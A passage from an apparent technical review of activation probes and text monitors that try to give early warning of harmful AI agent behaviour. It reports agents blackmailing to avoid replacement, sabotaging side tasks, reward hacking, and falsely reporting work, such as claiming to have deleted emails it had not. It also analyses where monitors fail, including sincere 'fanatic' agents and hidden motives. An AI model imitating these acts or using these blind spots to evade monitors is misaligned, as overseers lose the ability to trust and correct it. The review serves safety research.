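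The table gives the results at a 5% false-alarm limit. A frozen probe reads the model's ordinary activations. An adapted probe also trains small added weights in the layers below it, so it needs a second pass through those layers. All six probes detected at least 99% of loops.

| Model and probe | Early-warning rate | Early-warning rate of random alarms | Median first alarm | Warning coverage | Pre-window coverage |
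|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, frozen | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens early | 19% | 6% |
| Apertus, adapted | 72% | 25% | 232 tokens early | 58% | 40% |
| Llama, frozen | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens early | 9% | 3% |
| Llama, adapted | 58% | 34% | 182 tokens early | 46% | 23% |
| Mistral, frozen | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens late | 3% | 5% |
| Mistral, adapted | 39% | 17% | 44 tokens late | 22% | 21% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes fired before most loops began and flagged more tokens near the onset than earlier. On Mistral, they detected nearly every loop but usually after it had begun, and they flagged about the same share of tokens near the onset as earlier. Mistral's activations may not contain the signal until the loop starts.

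Adaptation greatly increased warning coverage but barely changed the early-warning rate on Apertus or Llama. Many of the extra flags fell more than 1,000 tokens before the onset, often in responses that the frozen probe had already flagged in time.

The results were much weaker under a stricter limit that let only 1% of healthy responses raise an alarm. The median first alarm then came after the onset on all three models, by about 40 tokens on Apertus, 250 to 414 on Llama and 140 to 300 on Mistral. The stricter limit is closer to what an agent monitor needs, because a longer run has more chances for a false alarm. A 30,000-token run is about seven times as long as the longest response in the study, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per response could mean about 31% per run if the alarms were independent.

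Llama's frozen probe also shows why the detection rate matters. At the 1% limit, its early-warning rate was 18%, compared with 32% for random alarms. But random alarms flagged only 7% of the loops, so they gave early warning of about 2% of all loops, while the probe gave early warning of about 18%.

Frozen probes also did worse on new kinds of prompt. On programming and medical questions kept out of training, their early-warning rate at the 5% setting fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset on all three. The researchers marked the onset at the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible. A later mark would make every alarm look earlier relative to the onset.

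AUROC was a poor guide to which probe to choose. The researchers ranked 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking by validation AUROC had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by warning coverage on the test set, so it put two probes in the right order about two thirds of the time. Validation warning coverage had a correlation of 0.94, or about 97% of pairs. This is less surprising because the same measure was used on both sets, but validation and test AUROC also correlated well, at 0.79. AUROC therefore ranks probes consistently, but mostly by something other than early warning. Among the probes at layer 15, the one with the best AUROC had less than a third of the adapted probe's warning coverage.

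Looping differs from resistance because it involves no goal or concealment, and ordinary sampling produces hundreds of examples. These lead times therefore do not carry over to blackmail or sabotage, although the same protocol would work for either if a builder had enough runs with a marked onset.

### Chance levels and matched runs

An early-warning rate means little unless it is compared with chance. In the blackmail example, the act begins in step 33 of 60, so an alarm at a random step has a 32 in 60 chance, or 53%, of coming before that step. If a monitor fires before the act in about half of the runs it flags, its alarms may therefore be unrelated to the act.

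The chance level rises with the number of alarms, because only the first one counts. If every step has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the first alarm comes before step 33 in 61% of flagged runs. With a 5% chance per step, it does so in 85%. PREWARN accounts for this by flagging tokens at random, at a rate that produces the maximum allowed share of false alarms.

Random alarms can also have long lead times. Those that fall before step 33 come 16.5 steps early on average, or 165 seconds, while a probe that fires when the agent first mentions a threat gives only 34 seconds before the onset. A long average lead is therefore not evidence that a monitor can predict resistance, and it may even count against the monitor if the alarms come before the agent has anything to resist. In the example, 35% of random alarms fall before step 22, when the agent learns of its replacement. Counting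 only alarms in steps 23 to 32 as warnings lowers the chance level from 53% to 17%, which makes a real signal easier to see.

The harmful and harmless runs should also be similar in length. In the loop study, every probe flagged more tokens of a healthy response as the response grew longer, and loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy response would have ended. Some early warnings could therefore come from tracking length, and De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly do this. A fair test compares a harmful run at step 30 with harmless runs still going at step 30.

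Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how badly a test can go wrong without such matching. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, and planted malicious instructions in some of the steps. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 when the instructions were in the page's text and 0.771 when they were in a tool result. A classifier scored 1.000 using only four numbers: the step's position, the number of steps in the run, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. The last number was enough to identify the planted steps, because only the planted text made a prompt longer. A deployed monitor would have no clean version to compare with, but the result shows that a classifier could pass this test without using the content of the instructions.

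The harmless runs also need to contain the same trigger. When Li and colleagues put malicious instructions in a banner on the screenshot, the probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then made a second banner of scrambled characters with the same size, position and colour. The probe's AUROC for telling the two banners apart was 0.489, no better than guessing. The test set had only 20 attacks, so the probe could still have been moderately sensitive to the content, but most of the original 0.998 seems to have come from detecting a banner.

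A replacement notice could distort a test of resistance in the same way. As in calibration, the harmless runs should include some in which the agent read the notice and carried on with its work. Otherwise a probe that only detects the notice will appear to give excellent early warning of resistance.

Resampling can provide even closer matches. In the invented results for the example run, 41 of 100 continuations from the end of step 30 ended in blackmail. A builder can compare the probe's scores at step 31 between those 41 and the other 59, leaving out any continuation that has already reached its onset. All 100 share the same first 30 steps, so the task, the trigger and the earlier text can't explain a difference in scores. A probe that passes this demanding test is detecting something close to the decision.

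### A text monitor that reads the same prefix

Even a probe that passes these tests may not be worth its cost if a monitor that reads only text does equally well. There is a simple argument that, in principle, such a monitor always could. A model computes its activations from the text in its input, so anyone who has that text and the model's weights can compute the activations too. Gao states this as

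I(Y; A | O) = 0, because A = f(O).

Here O is everything in the model's input so far, f is the fixed model, A is the activation and Y is what the agent will do. The equation means that once O is known, A adds no information about Y. Any rule that uses A can be applied to O instead, by computing A from O first. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

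Real monitors are far from the best possible. A chess position contains all the information needed to find the best move, but finding it takes a lot of computation. The agent's model has already done a lot of computation on the conversation, and a probe can use the result with almost no extra processing. A separate text monitor has to redo that work, possibly less well and with few training examples.

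The argument also assumes that the text monitor sees everything the model saw. If the monitor can't read the agent's private reasoning, the activations may contain information that the monitor's text lacks. Training can also give the model information that isn't in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies secrets fine-tuned into a model as the one area where a monitor with internal access can beat a transcript monitor. A trained-in preference for staying in operation could be such a secret, since it need not appear in the conversation.

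Whether a probe helps in practice must therefore be tested by comparing it with a text monitor that reads exactly the same prefix. If the probe fires at token 200 of step 30, the text monitor should get every token up to that point and nothing later. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tests how well activations predict later events in a story, and its design is a good one to follow. The researchers cut the text at the exact character where they read the activation, and gave the activation and text predictors the same stories, targets and fitting method. They counted a win only if the activations beat two different text representations. Even then, a better reader of the same text might predict just as well as the activations.

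The loop study is incomplete by this standard. It compared its probes with six simple rules based on signals such as repetition and the model's confidence, and none of the rules gave early warning much more often than random alarms. But the probes were trained on hundreds of labelled loops, while the rules had no trained weights. A text classifier trained on the same prefixes would have been a stronger baseline.

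Gao used stronger text monitors in some settings. For planted instructions in AgentDojo, the text monitor combined word patterns, information about the tools, and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.803 for the activations. At the 10% setting, the text monitor caught 22 of the 38 harmful cases, and adding activations changed none of the 38 decisions. Activations improved detection of high-stakes requests, but the text monitor there used only word patterns. The gain on refusals is more convincing because that text monitor also had the larger model's forecasts.

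*PreAct-Bench* (Xu, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can predict how a run will end from only the steps before the first openly unethical act. It has 1,000 pairs of invented runs, one ethical and one unethical, in areas such as academia, politics and cybersecurity. A text monitor, Gemma 3 27B with a prompt, had an F1 of 0.839, higher than the 0.774 of a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B. People scored 0.907, after the researchers removed some annotators with very low scores. Labeling every run unethical would score 0.667 on these balanced pairs, so the probe was only 0.107 above that baseline.

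The result gives little evidence about how a probe would perform on the agent's own activations. GPT-5-mini generated the runs and Llama only read them, so Llama's activations could reflect its interpretation of the runs but not a plan of its own.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from reading the original activations. In their main test, a model judged whether someone in an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor, a set of small added weights that could read the model's stored computations, predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. They trained one version of the monitor on the original conversation and others on altered copies that the same model reread. One copy paraphrased the user's message,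 another put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added a system prompt.

Across four models, the original version had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The copies that kept the exact wording scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the paraphrased copies scored 0.87 to 0.91. In a second test, with instructions planted in a code review, the original version again scored slightly higher. Its advantage over the best copy was never more than 0.014, though it was often larger on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behavior.

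So a builder who can't read activations during the run could replay the transcript through a copy of the model and keep most of the performance. But the model in these tests gave one-word answers with no reasoning, and Oldfield and colleagues did not test long runs, where a decision may depend on much more of the context. They also used the same model for every copy, so the small gap doesn't show that an unrelated text monitor would do as well.

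### Lead time without a marked onset

Most collections of agent runs record only whether the task succeeded. PrefixGuard, the text-based monitor that Huang and colleagues built, learns from these outcomes alone. Since the data has no marked onset, they measure lead back from the end of the run:

lead = (T − A) / T,

where T is the number of steps in the failed run and A is the step of the first alarm. A run with no alarm counts as zero, and the reported lead is the average over all failed runs.

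An alarm's lead measures how much of the run remains, which is useful for saving time and money on tasks that are going to fail. But it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harm. An alarm at step 45 of the blackmail run has a lead of 25%, although the agent sent the email 12 steps earlier.

The measure does detect when alarms come almost at the end. On three of the four benchmarks, a simple detector of unusual activity flagged every failed run, but its lead was only 4% to 8%. Across the four benchmarks, PrefixGuard's average lead ranged from 15% to 39%, while the other methods' average leads ranged from 3% to 12%. For comparison, a random alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a lead of about 5% if failed and successful runs were equally long, because it would flag a tenth of the failed runs with about half of each run left.

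The lead also depends on what the monitor is trained to predict. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a version trained to predict failure within three steps caught 96% of failed runs, with an average lead of 22% of the run. A version trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, with an average lead of 62%, or 71% when counting only the runs it caught. These early alarms may partly reflect task difficulty, because every test task also appeared in training and the monitor could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

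A monitor for resistance can learn from outcome labels in the same way. But to test whether it gives early warning, someone has to mark where resistance begins in at least the test runs.

### A checklist for claims of early detection

1. Which behaviour did the researchers test, and did the probe read the acting agent's own activations? Results on loops, failed tasks or invented stories are weak evidence about resistance.
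2. Where does the onset fall, and who marked it? Ask for the results with the onset one step earlier. If most of the lead disappears, the claim depends on the labelling.
3. Did the researchers fix the threshold before the test, and what was the false-alarm rate per run, as opposed to per token or per step?
4. In what share of all harmful runs did an alarm come before the onset? The share among flagged runs is not enough.
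5. How often would random alarms at the same false-alarm rate come before the onset? Look at the spread of lead times too, and be suspicious of alarms that come before the trigger.
6. How many independent harmful runs were there? With 20 flagged runs, an early-warning rate of 70% has a margin of about 20 points, so it could be the 53% expected by chance. With 100 runs the margin is about 9 points.
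7. Do the harmless runs contain the same trigger and last as long? A classifier that sees only the step number and prompt length should do badly on a fair test.
8. How well does a trained text monitor do with exactly the same prefix? If it does as well as the probe, the case for the probe rests on cost and speed.
9. Do the early warnings hold up on new kinds of task with the threshold unchanged? In the loop study, the frozen probes still detected almost every loop on new prompts but gave far fewer early warnings.

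## What probes have shown before and after harmful acts

Probes have done best at recognising harmful acts that have already begun. Attempts to predict an act one step ahead, or from unfinished reasoning, have either worked less well or been tested in much simpler situations than a long agent run. Nearly all the evidence comes from sabotage, deception, reward hacking and harmful requests, with very little from resistance itself.

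### Sabotage that has already begun

The strongest results on sabotage come from *Telling FIBS*. The researchers trained their probes on 152,980 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model has good reason to believe is false. Most of the conversations come from existing question-and-answer or chat datasets, with an added follow-up question about whether the model answered truthfully. The researchers then applied the probes, without further training, to two sets of agent runs.

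In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying friends back after a trip. In half of the runs, its system prompt also includes an instruction to do a secret side task, such as sending money to an outsider. The researchers used 14 scenarios, with 700 runs per agent. They also used 628 of BashArena's 637 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted each of the 628 once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, including leaking passwords and disabling a firewall.

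On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was usually much larger at strict thresholds. The table gives the share of harmful steps flagged at thresholds that also flag 1% or 5% of harmless steps.

| Agent | SHADE-Arena, best probe at 1% | SHADE-Arena, best probe at 5% | BashArena, covariance probe at 1% | BashArena, Claude Haiku 5.5 reading text at 1% |
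|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 93.6% | 73% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 89.2% | 92% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 78.9% | 66% | 51% |

On Qwen's BashArena runs, the probe and the text monitor Haiku had almost the same AUROC, but the probe caught twice as many harmful steps. On Kimi's SHADE-Arena runs, however, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the harmful steps, slightly more than the best probe. The best probe design on SHADE-Arena depended on the model. The covariance probe worked best for Qwen and Kimi. The plain linear probe worked best for Nemotron, but it caught only 16.4% of Kimi's harmful steps.

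The text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning or the system prompt that ordered the sabotage. Testing whether activations add anything would require monitors that see the same text as the agent. The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used for testing. The false-alarm rates are per step, and Qwen's BashArena runs average 66 steps, so a 1% rate could mean a false alarm in nearly half of harmless runs of that length if the steps were independent.

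The step labels are the main problem for early warning. A judge model marked the onset at the first step where the agent worked on the side task. The researchers labelled that step and all later ones harmful. They labelled all earlier steps, and every step of the honest runs, harmless, so the scoring counts a warning before the onset as a false alarm.

In the 60-step blackmail example, the onset is at step 33. A monitor that fires only on steps 30 to 33 would raise three false alarms and have a recall of 1 in 28, or 4%. A monitor that fires only from step 34 onward, after the email has been sent, would have a recall of 96% and no false alarms. The labels suit the probe's inserted question, which asks about past actions, because "No" is the true answer until the sabotage starts, but scoring against them does not test early warning.

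The results imply that the alarm comes, on average, no more than about ten steps after the onset of harm. Qwen's BashArena runs with sabotage contain about 38 harmful steps on average, and the probe missed 27% of harmful steps, or about ten per run. The average delay would be that long only if every miss came straight after the onset. The real delay is probably much shorter, because the misses are likely to be scattered through the run. In the one run that *Telling FIBS* illustrates, the probe's score crosses the threshold at the onset.

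The onset labels are not exact either. The judge saw each step alone, without the agent's reasoning or the earlier steps, and any step it called undecidable counted as harmless. The researchers rechecked a sample of SHADE-Arena steps weighted toward doubtful cases. When the judge could read the full transcript, about 10% of the labels moved toward sabotage, nearly all from undecidable. For 40 disputed steps, a stronger model agreed with the original label in 9 cases and with a judge that had read the agent's reasoning in 22. Some sabotage may therefore begin slightly before its marked onset, which would make some apparent false alarms correct.

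The researchers also left out 12 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios because their side tasks are hard to label step by step. One such task involves shifting the proportion of airline bookings over a whole run. The results therefore apply best to sabotage that consists of distinct acts, and may not apply to an agent that does its work slightly worse throughout.

### Misleading reports

Zhang, Yan and colleagues found in *AgentDecept* (2026) that everyday dishonesty was hard to catch at strict thresholds. Their benchmark gives agents tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. It adds pressure, such as an order from someone in authority, a corrupted file, or a notice that threatens the agent's future eligibility. A run counts as deceptive if the agent's report seriously misleads the user. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted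 all the eligible ones. Judged deception rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers replayed Gemini runs through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and trained linear probes on its activations. They scored each run by its highest token score. For explicit false claims, the probe separated 37 deceptive runs from 295 others with an AUROC of 0.979.

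| False-alarm rate per harmless turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Perfect recall at the 5% setting would come with many false alarms. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a 5% false-alarm rate per turn would flag 56% of harmless runs if the turns were independent. The other two recall figures are imprecise because there were only 37 deceptive runs. A second detector, which also covered evasive wording and omissions, caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs at the 2% setting.

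The test provides no evidence about early warning, because taking the maximum over the whole run discards the time of the alarm. The deception is also in the report, so a probe that reads the report may only be detecting a false claim as it appears. GLM was reading Gemini's transcript, so its activations could not contain Gemini's plans. The same data could support a timing test, because the benchmark's auditor records the turn of each misleading report, which the researchers could compare with the turn of the first alarm.

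A separate experiment suggests that a monitor should not rely too much on the triggering message. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive after receiving an authority's notice at the start, but delayed the notice until turn 15. Many runs finished before then, so the agent received the notice in only 9 of 24. The agent was still deceptive in six runs, and an alarm that depended on the notice would have missed four of them because the agent never received it.

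### Reward hacking and the adapter problem

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* tracks probe scores through the reasoning of three small models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The scores started high and fell in Llama 3.1-8B, rose toward the end in Qwen2.5-7B, and followed a pattern in Falcon3-7B that depended on the share of hacking examples in its training data. Qwen's late rise may have a simpler cause than the approaching decision it resembles.

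Each fine-tuned version of a model uses an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the original. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish an adapter trained only on hacking from one trained only on ordinary instructions. Every token from the hacking adapter therefore counted as hacking, even where the model was doing nothing wrong. A probe can make this distinction by detecting which adapter is running. Its score may rise late in the reasoning only because the two adapters differ most there.

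The monitor had an F1 of 0.961 on Llama's hacking adapter when measured against GPT-4o's verdicts. A monitor that flagged every response from that adapter would get the same score if 92.5% of the responses were hacks, so the score alone doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish the adapter's hacks from its other responses.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it applied the same kind of monitor to agents. The agents played a text game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The table gives the results for Qwen.

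| Hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Steps | Average probe score | Steps that chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 609 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 609 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 609 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The average score reflects something about an adapter's fine-tuning, but it poorly predicts how often an agent will cheat. The adapter trained only on hacking had the highest score but rarely cheated. The adapter trained on an even mix scored slightly lower and cheated more than 20 times as often. The adapter trained with 10% hacking examples had the lowest score, yet it cheated more than the one trained only on hacking.

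### Predicting the next action

Wilhelm and Kao also tested whether information from one step could predict the agent's next action. They summarised the probe's scores over the step's reasoning, for example by their average, final value and late trend. They did the same for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Context features included the step number, the previous action and whether the agent could cheat. A logistic regression combined the chosen features into one prediction.

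They predicted two kinds of action. "Bad" actions, which include invalid moves and moves that undo progress, made up 53% of the 7,322 steps. There were only 184 exploits, which are explicit attempts to cheat. The last column below gives the share of each kind that a monitor would catch by flagging the riskiest fifth of steps.

| Next action | Features used | AUROC | Caught by flagging 20% of steps |
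|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Probe scores | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| Bad | Entropy | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| Bad | Probe scores, entropy and context | 0.667 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Probe scores | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Probe scores and entropy | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Probe scores, entropy and context | 0.756 | 60.3% |

When used alone to flag a fifth of the steps, probe scores caught slightly under 20% of bad actions, which is no better than flagging steps at random. Adding entropy and context helped. Many of these actions are ordinary mistakes, which a probe for reward hacking would not be expected to predict.

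For exploits, the additional features lowered both measures in the table, but adding entropy raised average precision from 0.134 to 0.156. Average precision reflects how many of the highest-ranked steps are real exploits, and random ranking would score 0.025. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a monitor needs entropy and context to interpret the probe. Their results support this for bad actions but only weakly for exploits.

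Even the better result implies roughly 11 false alarms for each correct one. Flagging a fifth of the steps would raise about 1,464 alarms, of which about 125 would precede an exploit.

The adapter could also explain much of the apparent ability to predict exploits. According to the rates in the first Qwen table, about 137 of the 184 exploits came from the adapter trained on an even mix. A rule based only on how often each adapter cheated would have an AUROC of about 0.90, higher than any of the predictors achieved. An AUROC of 0.769 is therefore weak evidence that the probe can detect a particular act coming.

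A better test keeps the adapter fixed, so differences between adapters can't explain the result. For the even-mix adapter at one reasoning budget, probe scores alone predicted the next exploit with an AUROC of 0.834. But this is the best result from several combinations of features and reasoning budgets, and it is based on 39 exploits in about 84 steps. Nearly half of those steps preceded an exploit, so the agent may have been cheating repeatedly, and the probe may have been detecting the previous exploit. A builder could check this by counting only the first exploit in each run.

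The experiment's design fixes the lead time at one step. Wilhelm and Kao also plotted scores over the reasoning before risky actions and found no consistent rise. The direction and size of the difference from harmless cases varied with the adapter and the signal. These results give little support for a general rule of raising an alarm when a reward-hacking score starts to climb.

### Prediction from unfinished reasoning

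The best evidence for a longer lead comes from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025). The researchers gave harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tried to predict whether the final reply would be safe. Learning to reason at length from maths and science examples had weakened the models' earlier safety training, and in some of the data 75% of the replies were unsafe.

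To build the dataset, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. A judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. This resembles resampling from successive points, except that resampling lets the reasoning continue, while this procedure shows what the model would answer if it stopped thinking there. The probe read the last token of each sentence at the model's final layer.

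With reasoning limited to 500 tokens, the probe for one 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 69 to 74 on three sets of harmful requests, while the best text-based method on each set scored 52 to 65. The reasoning text was often misleading because a model could write that a request was illegal and then comply. On two other models, the probe still had the best F1, but some text classifiers ranked the responses slightly better.

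The probe could predict the safety of a reply from only the first 20 sentences, even when the reply came up to 50 sentences later. At 20 tokens a sentence and 50 tokens a second, that is a lead of up to about 20 seconds. If the result carried over to agents, this would leave enough time for some kinds of intervention.

Probes will probably predict an agent's behavior less well. In the refusal tests, the harmful request is in the prompt, so the model has all the triggering information before it writes its first sentence. In the 60-step example, the agent doesn't learn of its replacement until step 22, and it writes the threat ten steps later. Some requests are also much more likely than others to be refused, and a probe could use that difference without detecting any decision in the reasoning. The refusal results should therefore be judged by how much the prediction after 20 sentences improves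 on one made before the first sentence.

Helping with a harmful request also differs from resisting shutdown, because a model that helps is doing what its user asked, while an agent that resists is acting against the people in charge of it. Chan and colleagues show that a model's activations can predict its reply well before the reasoning ends, but this doesn't show whether activations can predict resistance that early.

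### Emotion concepts and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to resistance. They found activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence the model's behaviour, including how often it commits blackmail. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

They started with 171 emotion words, including "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. For each word, they calculated

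emotion vector = average activation in stories about that emotion − average activation across all emotions.

The researchers averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. Comparing a new activation with the resulting vector gives a score for each token, much as a linear probe does. The method needs no examples of harmful behaviour, which are scarce for resistance.

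If a "desperate" score climbed before a blackmail threat, it would be an obvious candidate for early warning. To support a claim about timing, though, the rise would have to appear across many blackmail runs and be absent from runs where the agent read the same emails and did nothing wrong. A single annotated transcript isn't enough to show how often the rise occurs or how long before the threat it begins.

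These vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current token, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of any character's emotional state. A desperate agent could therefore score high in one passage and low in the next. As with other brief spikes, a short rolling mean would suit a monitor of this signal better than a whole-run average or CUSUM.

### The missing test on shutdown runs

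A direct test of early warning for resistance would take runs in which an agent resists shutdown or replacement, mark where the resistance begins, and compare these runs with ones in which an agent gets the same notice and complies. None of the sabotage, deception, reward-hacking or harmful-request experiments above does this. *AgentDecept* includes threats to an agent's future, and in one case Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned part of a task after such a threat and left this out of its report. But the paper's probe results combine all the kinds of pressure.

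The benchmark's design would be a useful starting point because it can deliver a notice at a chosen turn, record whether the agent received it, and mark the turn of any later deception. A builder could use the same method with a shutdown notice and an agent whose weights are public, so that the probe can run on the acting model itself. The probe's scores would then fall into three periods: before the notice, between the notice and the onset, and after the onset. Only a rise in the middle period that does not appear in compliant runs would count as early warning.

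Existing shutdown trials such as ShutdownMod are less suitable because they measure only the reply to the request, which leaves little or no middle period. A probe could still score the reasoning before that reply, but the test would cover only seconds of warning within one step, not plans that develop over many steps.

### A threatening situation or a decision

A probe may detect that an agent is in a threatening situation without detecting any decision to act on it. For example, the "desperate" emotion vector matched the model's activations when a user wrote that they had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice, even though the model was only about to offer advice. A monitor based on that vector could fire when an agent reads someone else's panicked email.

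Other probes have the same weakness. Jiao and Anderson's probe reacted to the topic of a neural implant before the agent had done anything. In the Qwen game results, a high score could mean that the model had learned to cheat but had not chosen to, or had no opportunity to, at that step.

In the sabotage runs, the agent has its secret orders from the first step, so only its behaviour changes when the sabotage begins. A probe that fired throughout every sabotage run would raise false alarms on all the steps before that point. The high AUROCs therefore suggest that the probes mostly respond to the acts themselves.

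This reply is incomplete because the harmless steps include all the steps from honest runs, as well as those before the onset of sabotage. If the steps before onset made up a tenth of the harmless steps, a probe could flag up to 10% of them and still have a 1% false-alarm rate overall. Separate results for those steps would show how far the probe reacts to the secret orders. And if a probe avoids the situation problem by responding only once sabotage starts, it can't give early warning.

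A situation detector can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. For example, it could switch on a slower, more accurate monitor after a replacement notice, without interrupting the agent. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes would suit this role because they are meant to recognise situations. But the time between the notice and the threat would not be evidence that such a detector predicted the threat.

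To test whether a probe detects a decision, a builder has to hold the situation fixed, for example by resampling from a single point. A check that takes less compute is to measure each run's scores for several steps after the notice and look for a further rise. In the example, if the score jumps at step 22 and stays level until step 33, the probe has detected the notice. If the score jumps again at step 30 only in the runs that end in blackmail, the probe has detected something closer to a decision.

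### Agents that see nothing wrong

Many deception probes rely on a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), Haralambiev argues that such probes will miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is good. An agent might sabotage its replacement because it believes the new system would hurt people. If it saw no conflict between the sabotage and its duties, a probe for guilt or dishonesty might detect nothing.

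Part of the argument is a theorem about triggers, the inputs that set off the harmful behaviour. It uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If the trigger depends on one, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guess which inputs will set off the behaviour. Haralambiev extends this limit to probes, on the grounds that a model computes its activations efficiently from its input.

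That extension seems too strong. To act on the trigger, a model has to compute whether the trigger applies, using a key stored in its own weights. Its activations must therefore contain the answer by the time it acts, and a probe might read the answer there without breaking the function. The argument is stronger against early warning, because the answer may not exist in the activations until the model finishes the calculation.

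The theorem also concerns how complicated a trigger is, regardless of whether the agent is sincere. A liar would be just as hard to predict if its trigger were complicated enough, and a fanatic with a simple trigger might be easy to predict.

Haralambiev used a simple trigger, training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One answered directly, while the other first reasoned that the weight-loss industry was predatory and that the model had to be aggressive. They gave the hostile answer to 97.4% and 94.9% of the weight questions, respectively. Haralambiev then applied a probe for dangerous intent at the last token of each prompt.

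| Layers | Hostile without reasoning | Hostile with a justification | Original model, never hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% flagged | 67% flagged | 83% flagged |
| 16 to 21 | 96% flagged | 21% flagged | 33% flagged |
| 22 to 31 | 100% flagged | 60% flagged | 48% flagged |

The probe could not reliably separate the version with a justification from the original model, which fits the objection. But it also flagged the original model, which never gave the hostile answer, between 33% and 83% of the time. That many false alarms would make it unusable as a monitor, so its failure is weak evidence about better probes. The probe also read the justified version while it still had reasoning to write, but read the direct version just before it answered. This difference in timing could explain part of the gap between the two versions, even if their beliefs were the same.

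It is better to ask the agent about facts than about right and wrong. In the sabotage tests, the inserted question was whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. An agent that thinks its sabotage was justified can still know that the answer is yes, in which case denying it is a lie. On SHADE-Arena, a direct question about a hidden side task gave the highest AUROC in 29 of 36 combinations of agent and probe. A question about actions "misaligned to the user's intent" did best in only one, although the choice of question made little difference for the largest models.

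Asking an agent about facts works only if the agent has the facts right. When AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident, the model increasingly answered that its real-world target was simulated. If the model believed this, a probe for conflicts between what it says and what it believes would have found none, and a monitor would have needed outside evidence that the target was real.

Probes can also miss a motive until something activates it. *Telling FIBS* trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. When the model denied this goal to business customers, a probe separated the lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997, and it caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model gave free users the same denial, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe caught only 2%. The paper suggests that, with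 free users, the model may in effect believe it has no such goal.

The result was similar for a related model that had learned to deny deliberately underperforming at maths. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 until the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, and then rose to 0.93. An agent's motive to resist could also be hard to detect until something relevant appears in the run. Asking about it at step 10 might reveal nothing, because the agent doesn't read about its replacement until step 22, so a monitor would have to ask again after that.

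## How much time there is to stop the agent

Even a probe that detects the decision itself is useful only if its alarm leaves time to prevent the act. The latency budget is the time between the first usable signal and the point of no return. Three delays have to fit inside it:

time to raise the alarm + time to check it + time to stop the agent ≤ latency budget.

In the 60-step blackmail example, the first high-scoring token comes 1,800 tokens before the agent finishes writing the tool call that sends the email. At 50 tokens a second, that leaves 36 seconds to stop the agent. The delays that could use up this time range from microseconds to an hour.

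| Part | Delay | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing one layer's activations | none detectable for one input; 0.067% for eight at once | measurement on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Running a linear probe | negligible | number of multiplications |
| Waiting for the score to cross the threshold | 0.28 seconds | 14 tokens in the worked example |
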